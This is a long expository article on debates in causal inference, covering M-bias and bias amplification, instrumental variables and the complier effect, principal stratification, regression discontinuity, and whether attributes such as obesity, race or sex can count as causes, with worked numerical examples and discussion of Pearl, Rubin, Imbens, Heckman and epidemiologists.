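These shares come from a grid of numbers, not from real studies, so they don't measure how often adjustment does harm in practice. They do show that Pearl was right about signs when L is not a confounder, and that Ding and Miratrix's advice works well when L is a confounder. In the model with both features, adjusting was sometimes much worse. Across the cases where it was worse, it increased bias by an average of 2.42. Errors of that size can arise only when L almost determines the treatment.

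### Instruments and consequences of treatment

M-bias has received the most attention, but a covariate that strongly predicts treatment can do more damage. Suppose an unmeasured trait, U, such as motivation, affects enrollment in a course and later earnings with strengths u₁ and u₂. A measured covariate, L, affects enrollment with strength k₁ and earnings with strength k₂, and is unrelated to U. In the same kind of linear model, the biases are

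unadjusted: u₁u₂ + k₁k₂

adjusted: u₁u₂ / (1 − k₁²).

Adjusting for L removes the confounding by L but magnifies the confounding by U. If L is a lottery for places on the course, it affects earnings only through enrollment. L is then an instrument, k₂ is zero, and adjusting for L can only do harm. With u₁ = u₂ = 0.3 and k₁ = 0.8, adjustment raises the bias from 0.09 to 0.25, an effect called bias amplification. This happens because the lottery creates differences in enrollment that are unrelated to motivation. Comparing only people with the same lottery result discards those differences and leaves the ones that motivation helped to produce.

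The problem extends to covariates that are nearly instruments. In this example, adjusting for L increases the bias unless k₂ is above 0.2. Propensity-score models can lead researchers to pick covariates because they predict treatment well, and those may be the wrong ones. However, a covariate with a sizable effect of its own on the outcome is still worth including, and amplification does no harm if the measured covariates already remove all confounding. Pearl (2009) therefore went too far when he suggested, in an exchange on his blog, that the reason for excluding instruments applies to almost all variables that affect treatment.

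Rubin's advice never covered variables that the treatment affects. Both sides warn against adjusting for these as if they were ordinary covariates, since this can hide part of the effect. But adjusting for some consequences of treatment creates no bias. A drug's price is an example if it is connected with health only through the choice of drug, though adjusting for it may leave few people to compare. If smoking causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs, and an unmeasured trait influences both smoking and cancer, measurements of tar can help researchers estimate the effect of smoking, but they have to use a different formula from ordinary adjustment.

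### Rules that need only part of the graph

The back-door criterion handles all these cases if the researcher can draw the whole graph. In 2011, Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proposed a less demanding rule, the disjunctive cause criterion, under which the researcher adjusts for every pretreatment covariate that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. The researcher has to judge each covariate separately but does not need to know how the covariates affect one another. If some set of the measured covariates is enough to remove confounding, the set this rule selects is enough too.

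Seat-belt use causes neither smoking nor cancer, so a researcher following this rule does not adjust for it. The rule's guarantee does not hold when no set of measured covariates is enough to control for confounding, which is common in observational studies. The table compares the rule with adjusting for everything measured before treatment.

| Situation | Adjust for everything | Disjunctive cause criterion |
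|---|---|---|
| Exact M | Creates bias | No bias |
| M with correlated causes | Often reduces bias, but can increase it | Leaves all the confounding |
| M in which L is also a confounder | Leaves M-bias | Leaves M-bias |
| Instrument and unmeasured confounder | Amplifies bias | Amplifies bias |

Ding and Miratrix note that in the second row, the criterion requires adjusting for U₁ and U₂, which are unmeasured, though L might serve as a proxy for them. VanderWeele later addressed two of these failures by amending the rule to exclude known instruments and include proxies for unmeasured common causes of treatment and outcome. Both amendments require researchers to know more about the graph.

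Thoemmes prefers rules of this kind to adjusting automatically, because a researcher who always adjusts for everything would never know whether a study was one where this does harm. Thoemmes and some colleagues once spent many hours drawing a graph for a study of chronic pain and depression and ended up adjusting for every pretreatment covariate, which is probably the usual result. Adjusting for pretreatment covariates is a sensible default. The exceptions worth looking for are variables that strongly predict treatment but have little connection with the outcome except through treatment.

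### What each side has conceded

Pearl accepts that a pure M may be rare and that adjusting for most available covariates reduces bias. He also accepts that a Bayesian need not exclude any measurement in advance, provided the model correctly describes how treatment and outcomes come about. He admitted he had not known that Bayesian methods could recover an average effect from two groups whose separate effects the data do not determine.

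Ding and Miratrix agree that M-bias can be large when a system is close to deterministic or the signs are unfavorable. They also agree that researchers should check for this where they can. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who defended Rubin in the 2009 exchange, said Rubin would not put an instrument or a consequence of treatment into a propensity score, and that it was unfortunate if others did. Rubin would include such variables in a larger model, but not as ordinary predictors. In *Rubinism* (2009), Gelman separates Rubin's theory of potential outcomes from his Bayesian approach to data analysis, and agrees with Pearl that the theory does not require conditioning on everything.

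In July 2009, Pearl declared the disagreement resolved, but Rubin had taken no part in the exchange. The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda)* quotes a later passage in which Rubin cited his second reply to the letters for an example of the "bad practical advice" that graphs can encourage.

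## Which assumptions are easier to state without a graph?

A graph expresses assumptions through its missing arrows, so it cannot express the assumption that an offer of training never discourages anyone from enrolling. Economists rely on many such assumptions about the direction or shape of an effect.

The best-known example involves instrumental variables. If some participants in a randomized trial ignore their assignment, Z, the assignment can serve as an instrument for the treatment they actually take. Let A(z = 1) be the treatment a person would take if assigned to the treatment group, and A(z = 0) the treatment they would take if assigned to the control group. There are four types of people:

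| Type | A(z = 0) | A(z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | 1 | 1 |
| Never-taker | 0 | 0 |
| Complier | 0 | 1 |
| Defier | 1 | 0 |

The analysis needs an instrument that changes how many people take the treatment, and three assumptions:

1. **Exclusion:** Y(a, z = 0) = Y(a, z = 1) for every person, so we can write both as Y(a).
2. **Independence:** Z is independent of Y(0), Y(1), A(z = 0) and A(z = 1) taken together.
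3. **Monotonicity:** A(z = 1) ≥ A(z = 0) for every person, so there are no defiers.

A graph can show exclusion by having no arrow from Z to Y, and independence by having no causes that Z shares with A or Y. Assuming monotonicity does not change the graph.

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed what the three assumptions together identify. A person assigned to z has the outcome Y(0) + A(z)·[Y(1) − Y(0)]. By independence, the two groups differ on average by

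E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[(A(z = 1) − A(z = 0)) · (Y(1) − Y(0))].

The first factor on the right is 1 for compliers, −1 for defiers and 0 for everyone else. The difference is therefore

P(complier) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier] − P(defier) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | defier].

Monotonicity removes the second term. It also makes the share of compliers equal to the difference in uptake between the groups, so

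E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier] = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]).

Imbens and Angrist called this the local average treatment effect. It is also known as the complier effect.

### A trial with noncompliance

Suppose assignment to treatment raises uptake from 20% to 60% and the success rate from 42% to 50%. The complier effect is 0.08/0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

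EGAP's guide for experimenters, *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, shows how to calculate the share of each type. If there are no defiers, the 20% of the control group who take the treatment must be always-takers, and the 40% of the treatment group who decline it must be never-takers. Randomization gives both groups the same mix of types, so the remaining 40% are compliers.

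We can also calculate some success rates for each type from the data. Suppose 80% of the always-takers in the control group and 30% of the never-takers in the treatment group succeed, and 38% of the treatment group both take the treatment and succeed. Always-takers account for 16 of those 38 points (20% × 80%), so compliers account for the other 22, and their success rate with treatment is 22/40 = 55%. The same subtraction in the control group gives compliers a success rate of 35% without treatment.

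| Type | Share | Success if treated | Success if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | 80% | ? |
| Compliers | 40% | 55% | 35% |
| Never-takers | 40% | ? | 30% |

The trial provides no information about the two missing rates. If each can be anything from 0 to 100%, the average treatment effect (ATE) can be anything from −0.08 to 0.52.

Monotonicity is a cross-world assumption, because nobody can be in both groups at once. The data can still contradict the three assumptions taken together, for example if the subtraction gives compliers a negative success rate. But many violations can't be detected from the data. Suppose 50% of people are compliers, 10% are defiers, 10% are always-takers and 30% are never-takers. Uptake still rises from 20% to 60%. If treatment raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for compliers and 50 for defiers, assignment has no effect on overall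 success (0.5 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 0), even though treatment helps both compliers and defiers.

Monotonicity is more believable for some instruments than for others. Imbens and Angrist give the example of the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which assigned each date of birth a random number and called up men with low numbers first. Anyone who would have served with a high number would presumably also have served with a low one. In another of their examples, two officials screen applicants for a social program, and one accepts more people than the other. Monotonicity requires the more generous official to accept everyone the stricter one would accept. That is unlikely if, say, one cares more about work experience and the other about school records.

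Exclusion can also fail in a randomized study. A man with a low draft number might have stayed in college to avoid the army, and earned more as a result. Imbens recommends considering exclusion separately for always-takers and never-takers, since it may be plausible for only one group. Imbens also criticizes *The Book of Why* for using common sense to rule out a direct effect of assignment in a trial of a cholesterol drug, since side effects might lead some patients to stop taking the drug and look for another treatment.

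### Is the complier effect useful?

The 0.20 effect applies only to the compliers, the 40% of participants whose treatment depended on their assignment. Nobody can list these people, because a treated member of the treatment group could be a complier or an always-taker. A different instrument, such as a cash payment, would also produce different compliers. Critics therefore doubt that anyone would have asked about the complier effect before seeing the data.

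Heckman and Pinto (2023) describe a more general approach in *Econometric Causality*. They rank people by their reluctance to take the treatment, U, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If P(z) is the share of people who take the treatment when Z = z, a person takes it when P(z) ≥ U. Edward Vytlacil proved in 2002 that this model of choice is equivalent to monotonicity. In the trial above, always-takers have U up to 0.2, compliers have U between 0.2 and 0.6, and never-takers have U above 0.6.

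The marginal treatment effect is the average effect among people with a given reluctance:

MTE(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = u].

Suppose the effect falls steadily from 0.40 for the least reluctant people to −0.10 for the most reluctant. The average effect for U between 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.20, which matches the trial. But the ATE is 0.15, and a stronger incentive that raised uptake from 60% to 80% would benefit the additional people by only 0.05 on average. If a government assumed that these people would gain as much as the first compliers, it would overestimate their benefit fourfold.

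An instrument with many values, such as a subsidy that varies in small steps, can reveal the marginal effect directly. It is the slope of the average outcome with respect to uptake:

MTE(p) = d E[Y | P(Z) = p] / dp.

To learn the ATE this way without further assumptions, researchers need an instrument that moves uptake from 0 to 100%. Learning the average effect on the treated (ATT) requires less. If a trial's control group has no access to the treatment, there are no always-takers, and the complier effect equals the ATT.

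The complier effect is most useful when the instrument is the policy being considered. If a health service is deciding whether to make the same offer to similar people, compliers are the people whose treatment would change. The complier effect is much less useful for deciding whether to make the treatment compulsory.

### Outcomes that death leaves undefined

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin generalized the four types to other variables that treatment affects, an approach called principal stratification. A principal stratum is a group of people who have the same pair of potential values of such a variable. Heckman and Pinto trace the idea of principal stratification to Robins's 1986 paper.

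Survival is an important example. Suppose a trial measures quality of life after a year on a scale from 0 to 100. People who have died have no quality of life to measure, which is different from a missing questionnaire. Let S be 1 for people who survive the year. Y(1) − Y(0) is defined only for people who would survive either way, so the estimand is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(0) = S(1) = 1].

Suppose 80% of the treated and 60% of the controls survive, and that the treatment kills nobody, which is another monotonicity assumption. Then 60% of people would survive either way, 20% would survive only with treatment, and 20% would die either way. Quality of life averages 65 among treated survivors and 70 among surviving controls, so the treatment seems to make life worse.

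But a quarter of the treated survivors would have died without treatment, and they may be in poor health. If that quarter averages 50, the people who would have survived anyway average 70 with treatment (¾ × 70 + ¼ × 50 = 65), and the effect on them is zero. If that quarter averages 35, the effect is +5. Based on these averages alone, the effect could be anywhere from about −17 to +17.

A graph shows why comparing survivors is a mistake. Treatment and frailty both affect survival, so survival is a collider, and comparing only survivors links treatment to frailty. The graph does not define the estimand that should replace this comparison, because the stratum depends on S(0) and S(1) jointly. It also does not show the assumption that the treatment kills nobody.

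### Regression discontinuity

Some programs have a fixed cutoff. Suppose a college gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 70 on an exam. Let L be the score, and let A indicate whether the applicant gets the scholarship, so A = 1 if L ≥ 70 and A = 0 otherwise. Let Y be later earnings in hundreds of dollars a month.

Ignorability holds automatically, because everyone with the same score gets the same treatment. But this also means that overlap fails at every score, so the adjustment formula is useless. A regression discontinuity design replaces overlap with smoothness, the assumption that E[Y(0) | L = l] and E[Y(1) | L = l] have no jump at l = 70. If average earnings approach 25 as scores rise toward the cutoff and 28 as scores fall toward it, then

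E[Y(1) − Y(0) | L = 70] = 28 − 25 = 3,

or $300 a month. This is also a local effect, since it describes only applicants at the cutoff.

The graph has arrows from the score L to the treatment A, from L to the outcome Y and from A to Y, and it looks the same whether or not the potential outcomes jump at 70. Smoothness could fail if the college also admitted everyone above the cutoff to an honors program, or if graders raised favored applicants' scores above the cutoff. Researchers check for such manipulation with the McCrary test, which looks for a jump in the number of people at the cutoff. Imbens mentions causal graphs that other researchers have drawn for these designs, but finds an ordinary plot of outcomes against scores more informative.

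### Supply and demand

In a market, price and quantity are settled together. Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want 100 − 2p tons of fish and sellers offer 10 + p tons. Both functions give potential outcomes, and the market settles where they are equal:

100 − 2p = 10 + p, so p = 30 and the quantity is 40.

If a storm reduces what sellers offer by 15 tons at every price, the new price is 35 and the quantity is 30. The storm does not change how much buyers want at a given price, so it serves as an instrument for price:

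change in quantity / change in price = (30 − 40)/(35 − 30) = −2,

which is the slope of the demand function. The ratio has the same form as the complier effect. It would be misleading if demand also changed. If buyers happened to want 15 tons more on the day of the storm, the price would be 40 and the quantity 35, and the ratio would be −0.5, which is the slope of neither function.

We can force this market into the usual form of an SCM, with one equation per variable, by using demand as the equation for quantity and rearranging supply into an equation for price. The graph then has an arrow from price to quantity and another from quantity back to price, so it is cyclic. Imbens objects that this graph misrepresents the market, because the supply equation does not describe an effect of quantity on price. He also tries a graph in which the supply and demand functions jointly determine price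 and quantity, but two of its nodes are functions instead of variables, and it is unclear what the usual graphical rules imply for them.

Intervening on price also makes "quantity" ambiguous. Under do(p = 20), we delete the supply equation and get a quantity of 60, which is what buyers would want, but sellers would offer only 30. A single variable could represent both amounts before the intervention only because the market made them equal.

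Heckman and Pinto accept that deleting an equation is logically possible, but find it implausible in many economic settings. If supply stopped responding to price, buyers would face a different kind of market and might change their expectations, and therefore their demand. The storm requires no such deletion, but we still have to assume that the weather doesn't change the demand function. Their 2021 draft of *Econometric Causality* was harsher, concluding that Pearl's framework could not accommodate simultaneous equations at all. That conclusion is too strong, because an SCM can contain feedback if its equations have a unique solution.

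Heckman and Pinto also fault the Rubin model for ruling out simultaneity through SUTVA. The objection is fair if the units are individual buyers, because one buyer's purchases affect the price that others pay. Imbens avoids the problem by treating each market as a unit.

### Covariates that do not fit a DAG

Potential outcomes can also be simpler to use when the complications are among the covariates. Gorbach and colleagues give three examples in which ignorability holds and adjusting for the covariates gives the right answer, but a standard DAG is hard to draw or use.

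The first example concerns the effect of partial harvesting on a forest's later growth. The sizes of neighboring trees are related because the trees compete for space, and no tree's size is simply a cause of another's. In the numerical version, four covariates form a ring, and each is independent of the one opposite given the two in between. No DAG on these four variables implies exactly these independences. But treatment and the potential outcomes depend only on two of the covariates and on separate random errors, so adjusting for all four covariates identifies the ATE, which is −2.

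In the second example, two covariates affect each other:

L₁ = 0.1L₂ + e₁ and L₂ = 0.1L₁ + e₂.

Feedback of this kind is common in the signaling networks of cells. Adjusting for both covariates is again enough.

The third example has covariates that are exact functions of others, L₁ = L₂ + L₃ and L₄ = L₂ − L₃. Birth weight, for instance, determines whether doctors classify a newborn as unusually large. L₂ and L₃ are independent and equally variable, so the two open paths between L₁ and L₄ cancel and L₁ and L₄ are independent. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Algorithms that infer a graph from data often rely on faithfulness, so they could infer the wrong graph here. If L₂ varied more than L₃, the paths would no longer cancel, but the exact relations would still violate faithfulness. For example, L₁ and L₂ together determine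 L₃, so L₃ is independent of L₄ given L₁ and L₂, even though the graph has an arrow from L₃ to L₄. The problem is narrower than in the other examples because someone who already knows the graph can still use it to choose covariates.

Gorbach and colleagues also name graphical remedies:

| Covariates | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Undirected | Combine them into one node; if the relation comes from an unmeasured common cause, use mixed or ancestral graphs |
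| Cyclic | Combine them into one node; use separate variables for each point in time; use input/output SCMs, which allow cycles |
| Deterministic | Remove the redundant variables; use D-separation, a version of the blocking rule for exact functions |

Combining the covariates works because their relations to each other don't matter once we adjust for all of them. Combining may not work when the cycle is part of the effect, as with price and quantity. Formal methods for combining nodes exist only for directed graphs, so the forestry example needs a new method.

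These examples are easy to handle with potential outcomes partly because their equations guarantee ignorability. A real forester would have to judge whether the four measurements were enough for ignorability to hold.

### Heckman and Pinto's case against both frameworks

Heckman and Pinto think economists should not replace their own tradition, which goes back to Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo in the 1930s and 1940s, with either framework. Economists in that tradition define a cause by a thought experiment within a model of how people behave. The model should explain why people choose a treatment and help forecast the effects of untried policies.

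Heckman and Pinto's main complaint about potential outcomes is that researchers state independence assumptions without writing down the equations or unobserved causes that would justify them. One example is Teppei Yamamoto's method for finding how much of an effect on compliers works through an intermediate variable, M. It assumes that, among compliers who take the same treatment, potential values of M are independent of the potential outcomes. In the graph Heckman and Pinto draw for this assumption, a person's type has to account for everything that influences both M and the outcome, and they can think of no plausible economic reason why it would. The types come from potential outcomes, but the graph makes it easier to judge this assumption, which looks like a natural extension of the complier effect.

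Heckman and Pinto criticize Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for deriving the effects of interventions from a graph. The rules use only the independences that the graph implies, so they cannot use monotonicity or the assumption that an equation is a sum of separate parts. Economists often need such restrictions to identify an effect. Their alternative keeps the equation for the treatment people choose and adds a second treatment variable for the value a researcher sets, much as a SWIG does. Analysts can then apply ordinary probability theory together with any restrictions on the equations.

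Both criticisms are partly overstated. Heckman and Pinto believe that the marginal treatment effect requires structural equations, but by Vytlacil's theorem, reluctance, U, can be constructed from the potential treatments A(z). They also point out that do-calculus fails to identify treatment effects with an instrument. The ATE is indeed not identified, even under monotonicity, as the missing entries in the trial's table show. Monotonicity does identify the complier effect, but do-notation cannot express that effect.

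### Pearl's reply

Imbens argues that monotonicity and other shape restrictions are easy to state with potential outcomes and that DAGs do not naturally represent them. Economic theory supplies many such restrictions, for example that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Imbens and Rubin raised the point in a 1995 comment on Pearl's work, and Imbens wrote 25 years later that nobody had dealt with it.

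Pearl replies that an assumption cannot logically be easy to state in one framework and hard in the other, because SCMs include potential-outcome notation. He writes monotonicity identically in both frameworks. In an SCM, the absence of defiers means that f_A(1, e) ≥ f_A(0, e) for every value of the error term e, where f_A is the equation for treatment as a function of the instrument. The derivation of the complier effect then carries over line by line.

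This answers a claim about SCMs, but Imbens's claim was about DAGs. What an SCM can state is different from what its graph shows and what the graph's algorithms use:

| Assumption | An SCM can state it | The DAG shows it | Do-calculus uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of the instrument | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | No | No |
| Smoothness at a cutoff | Yes | No | No |
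| Price and quantity settled together | Yes, with a unique solution | No | Not in its standard form |

Pearl and Mackenzie concede the point about algorithms in *The Book of Why*, writing that instruments "help us uncover causal information that goes beyond the do-calculus". A researcher who derives the complier effect in an SCM uses potential outcomes for the key step, and the graph supplies only the exclusion and independence assumptions.

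Pearl notes that most instruments economists use are valid only after adjustment for other variables, and a graph can help substantially in choosing those variables. For example, if a program sends more offers to cities, and city residents earn more, the offer is a valid instrument only among people who live in similar places. Assuming monotonicity does not help to find this problem.

The two also disagree about heterogeneity, meaning that a treatment's effect differs between people. Imbens considers it an advantage of potential outcomes that they handle heterogeneity easily. Pearl answers that SCMs with unrestricted equations have allowed for it since 1995. The equations do allow for it, since f(a, e) can give each person a different effect. But the graph is the same whether a treatment helps everyone equally or helps half the population and harms the rest, and it has no separate symbol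 for compliers.

Other researchers have since used the equations themselves. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) distinguishes work that identifies counterfactuals by restricting the causal structure from work that restricts the mechanisms. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) takes the second approach. It studies the probability that a person who had an exposure and then the outcome would have had the outcome without the exposure. In general the data give only a range for this probability. If all the variables are yes-or-no and no equation lets an increase in a cause reduce its effect, the probability is the top of that range when the exposure, the outcome and everything between them occurred.

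## Can something nobody can manipulate be a cause?

According to Holland and Rubin, who coined the motto "no causation without manipulation", every treatment must be something that somebody could assign. In Holland's 1986 account, only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes, even if the experiment would be unethical or impractical, such as making people smoke.

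Holland compared three explanations of why a student did well on an exam: her teacher coached her, she studied, or she is a woman. The teacher could have left her uncoached, so her score without coaching is a potential outcome. Studying is harder to classify because it is voluntary, and preventing her from studying is different from her choosing not to. Being a woman is an attribute, and in Holland's view she could not have a different sex and still be the same unit. If A is an attribute, Y(1) exists only for units with A = 1 and Y(0) only for units with A = 0, so Y(1) − Y(0) is undefined for every unit, not just unobserved as in an ordinary study. On this view, the third explanation means only that women do better than men on average, and an arrow from sex to exam scores is meaningless.

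Pearl disagrees: "Surely we have causation without manipulation." The moon causes tides, for example, though nobody can move it. On his blog, he adds that the economists who developed structural equations would not have hesitated to write earthquake damage as a function of the earthquake's intensity. He considers a variable a cause if other variables respond to it, so sex is a cause because hormone levels and height depend on it.

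### Does obesity shorten life?

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, applied the maxim to studies that compare death rates across levels of body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. These studies do not specify how an obese person would reach a lower BMI. Different methods could give the same person different risks of death at the same BMI, so they are hidden versions of the treatment. Hernán and Taubman concluded that the studies violate consistency and do not answer a well-defined causal question.

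Suppose three programs each lower a person's BMI from 35 to 30. The figures are invented.

| Program | Years of life gained through lower weight | Years gained or lost in other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exercise | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Surgery | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If Y is length of life, Y(BMI = 30) has three values for this person. We could not use a survey to choose among them. If half the people with a BMI of 30 got there by exercise and half by diet, they would outlive otherwise similar people with a BMI of 35 by 1.5 years, but none of the programs has that effect.

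In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) defines the effect of obesity as the effect of do(obesity), a virtual intervention in which nature changes a person's weight and leaves everything else as it was, apart from the processes that respond to weight. He agrees that diet and exercise can have different effects. Scientists often reason about causes the way he does. We can change the pressure in a tire only by changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, but we can still ask how tire pressure affects the smoothness of a ride. Doctors likewise discuss the effects of blood pressure without specifying what raised it.

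Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, explains what such a number is good for. Let A be weight and I a diet that affects length of life only through weight. If weight and length of life have no common causes apart from the diet, then

E[Y | do(i)] = Σₐ P(A = a | do(i)) · E[Y | do(a)].

The first factor is the diet's effect on weight, which a short trial can measure. The second is the virtual effect of weight, which researchers can estimate once and reuse for other diets. If the virtual effect is zero, researchers can conclude that a drug that only reduces weight cannot prolong life, without waiting decades for the results of a trial. If a new drug prolongs life by more than the virtual effect predicts, some of the benefit must come from something other than weight loss.

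Pearl proposes indirect tests of the virtual effect, since nobody can test it directly. Suppose health-conscious people eat better and also live longer for other reasons, but this trait is linked to weight only through diet. Researchers can then estimate the effect of weight from survey data by adjusting for diet, and use the formula to predict the results of a trial that assigns diets at random. If the results contradict the prediction, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Agreement would support the model without proving it.

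Imbens does not see what do(obesity) means if the effect depends on the method used to change obesity, or why anyone would care about an intervention that nobody can envision. A government chooses between policies such as subsidizing exercise and paying for surgery, so it needs the last column of the table. Imbens also argues that researchers cannot judge confounding without specifying an intervention. A patient's earlier diet may confound the effect of surgery, but if the treatment is advice that changes what people eat, diet is part of how the treatment works, and adjusting for it would hide some of the effect.

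He and Rubin had a similar discussion about the "causal effect of child poverty" in a course Rubin taught in 1995. They considered the question ill-posed, since moving poor children to richer families and giving their parents money are very different interventions. The discussion led to the study of lottery winners mentioned earlier, which estimates the effect of one way of becoming richer.

The two numbers serve different purposes. A health minister choosing between the three programs would be misled by Pearl's number, which ranks them equally. A company deciding whether to develop a new weight-loss drug would learn little from the effect of exercise. It would want to know what weight loss does by itself, as would a scientist studying how fat damages the heart.

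However, the virtual intervention is well defined only if weight is described in enough detail. Fat around the waist may be more dangerous than fat on the hips, and in that case the effect of removing fat depends on where it is removed. Pearl accepts that BMI is a crude measure and that obesity should ideally be described by several characteristics. He thereby concedes part of Hernán and Taubman's argument, because the studies they criticized used BMI. The remaining disagreement is about whether researchers must specify only the resulting state of the body or also how people reach it.

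### Race and sex

*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2017) discusses the claim that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of some disease if they had been Afro-Caribbean. The claim leaves unclear whether we should imagine them with different genes, with different parents, or as the same children in the same families but with darker skin. Each version could give a different number.

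A virtual intervention may not help here, because do(a) requires replacing the equation for A without changing the other equations. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) uses an object's color to show how this can fail. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so color cannot be a separate cause of shade. If being Black in a particular society partly consists of occupying a certain social position, then race and social position may be related in the same way. The problem is less serious for some questions about sex, such as how an embryo's later hormone levels would differ if it had a Y chromosome in place of its second X. It is more serious for questions about salary, because the same change would affect salary through almost everything that happened in the person's life.

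Researchers therefore often study something they can change, such as an employer's perception of race. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to job advertisers in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each a name that sounded either white or Black. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The experiment avoids Holland's objection because it varies the name on a résumé rather than anyone's race. The unit is an employer considering a résumé, and that employer could have received the same résumé with either name.

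Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) ran a much larger version, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest U.S. companies. Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and about 23% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The gap is smaller than in 2004, but the two experiments covered different employers and jobs, so the comparison does not show that discrimination declined.

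The same approach works for sex. Imbens finds the statement "she did not get the position because she is a woman" unclear until someone specifies an intervention, such as hiding the candidate's sex from the people who decide. Some orchestras do this by having musicians audition behind a screen, and Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse (2000) studied the effect. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes Weinberger's proposal to generalize the idea by manipulating signals, variables that reliably track an attribute nobody can change.

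Other researchers study the effect of changing something other than race or sex. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested in 2014 that researchers ask how much of a racial inequality in health would remain if they changed factors such as education or income. Daniel and colleagues give an example in which sex only defines the groups. A committee setting British guidelines on alcohol reviewed the effects of drinking on men and women separately, and recommended the same limit for both. It needed to know the effect of alcohol on each sex, but not the effect of changing a person's sex.

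### What a résumé experiment leaves out

A name is only one thing people associate with race, and it may also suggest social class. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of attributes such as skin color, dialect and neighborhood. Researchers can vary one attribute at a time, but this does not give the effect of all of them together.

Holding everything else constant can also hide discrimination that happened earlier. Suppose employers call back 20% of applicants who have done an internship and 10% of those who have not, whatever their race. If half of white applicants but only a fifth of Black applicants have done one, the callback rates are 15% and 12%. A résumé experiment would show no gap, because it gives both groups the same internships. If Black students had fewer internships because companies turned them away, the experiment would miss the effect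 of that discrimination on later callbacks.

Some critics conclude that potential outcomes are the wrong tool for defining discrimination. One of them, quoted in *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), argues that race "cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment". *Which Effect of Race?* points out that these critics and the researchers who vary one cue at a time both assume that a causal effect must compare two situations in which everything else is equal. The definition of a potential outcome does not require this. A treatment can change several things at once, as long as researchers specify them. For example, researchers could compare how an employer responds to two applicants whose names, schools and work experience all differ in ways typical of their racial groups. This would measure the combined effect of those differences on the employer's response, but researchers would have to decide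 which differences to include, and that depends on what they think race is.

The résumé experiments are strong evidence that employers treat applicants differently because of the race they perceive. But the experiments do not measure every effect of racism on a person's chances of finding work.

### How specific must an intervention be?

Some epidemiologists think the emphasis on interventions has harmed their field. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that what people can manipulate changes over time. Doctors considered high cholesterol a cause of heart disease long before they had statins to lower it. If only feasible interventions count, cholesterol became a cause when someone found a way to change it. Medical research often identifies a cause first and then looks for a way to control it.

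They also argue that if interventions must be well specified, researchers would have to answer an endless series of questions before they could ask the one they started with. Hernán and Taubman thought an hour of strenuous exercise a day was a better example of a treatment than obesity. But running, cycling and boxing may have different effects, as may sprinting and running longer distances. Sometimes the details hardly matter. For example, lowering blood pressure is generally beneficial whichever type of drug is used.

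Daniel and colleagues reply that an intervention must be specific but need not be feasible. Nobody can prevent a child from inheriting a harmful mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, but we can easily imagine the child inheriting the normal version with everything else the same. An intervention on BMI is less clearly specified because a person could become thinner in many ways. They also mention a study that estimated how many deaths in intensive care would be avoided if no patient caught an infection in the hospital, although no known measure could prevent every infection.

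Daniel and colleagues distinguish the claim that an exposure causes a disease from a claim about how large the effect is. They think it would be strange to deny that sex or race can be a cause in the first sense. To understand a claim about the size of an effect, readers need to know what the comparison is. Under suitable assumptions, even a study of obesity can meet this requirement if we interpret it as VanderWeele and Hernán interpreted the loneliness study. It then estimates the effect of giving people a random mix of the characteristics found among thinner people. They admit that this estimate is of limited use for immediate policy, though it can help scientific understanding.

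In *Authors' Reply*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) answered a similar defense by VanderWeele, Hernán and others. They welcomed the statement that interventions need not be feasible, but said that most of the field's teaching and examples had suggested otherwise. They still could not see why an hour of exercise was better defined than a BMI of 25 instead of 35, or why changing someone's socioeconomic status was better defined than changing their race. They would accept the methods as one approach to causal inference, suited to causes with well-specified interventions, but not as a general theory of it.

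In principle, the questions end once the remaining differences between versions of a treatment no longer matter, but Vandenbroucke and colleagues are right that nobody knows in advance where that point is. If researchers define exercise too narrowly, some kinds of people in their data will never have done it, so overlap will fail. Hernán himself recommends a compromise between precision and overlap.

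The epidemiologists also disagree about evidence from time trends. Fisher's theory that a gene caused both smoking and lung cancer lost credibility partly because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, faster than a gene could have spread. Vandenbroucke and colleagues note that such trends are very weak evidence by themselves and look nothing like a trial, yet they helped to rule out this alternative to smoking as the cause. They see no place for this reasoning in an approach that judges each study by how closely it resembles an experiment. Daniel and colleagues respond that researchers in their tradition do use time trends, and have worked out when such data can answer a causal question.

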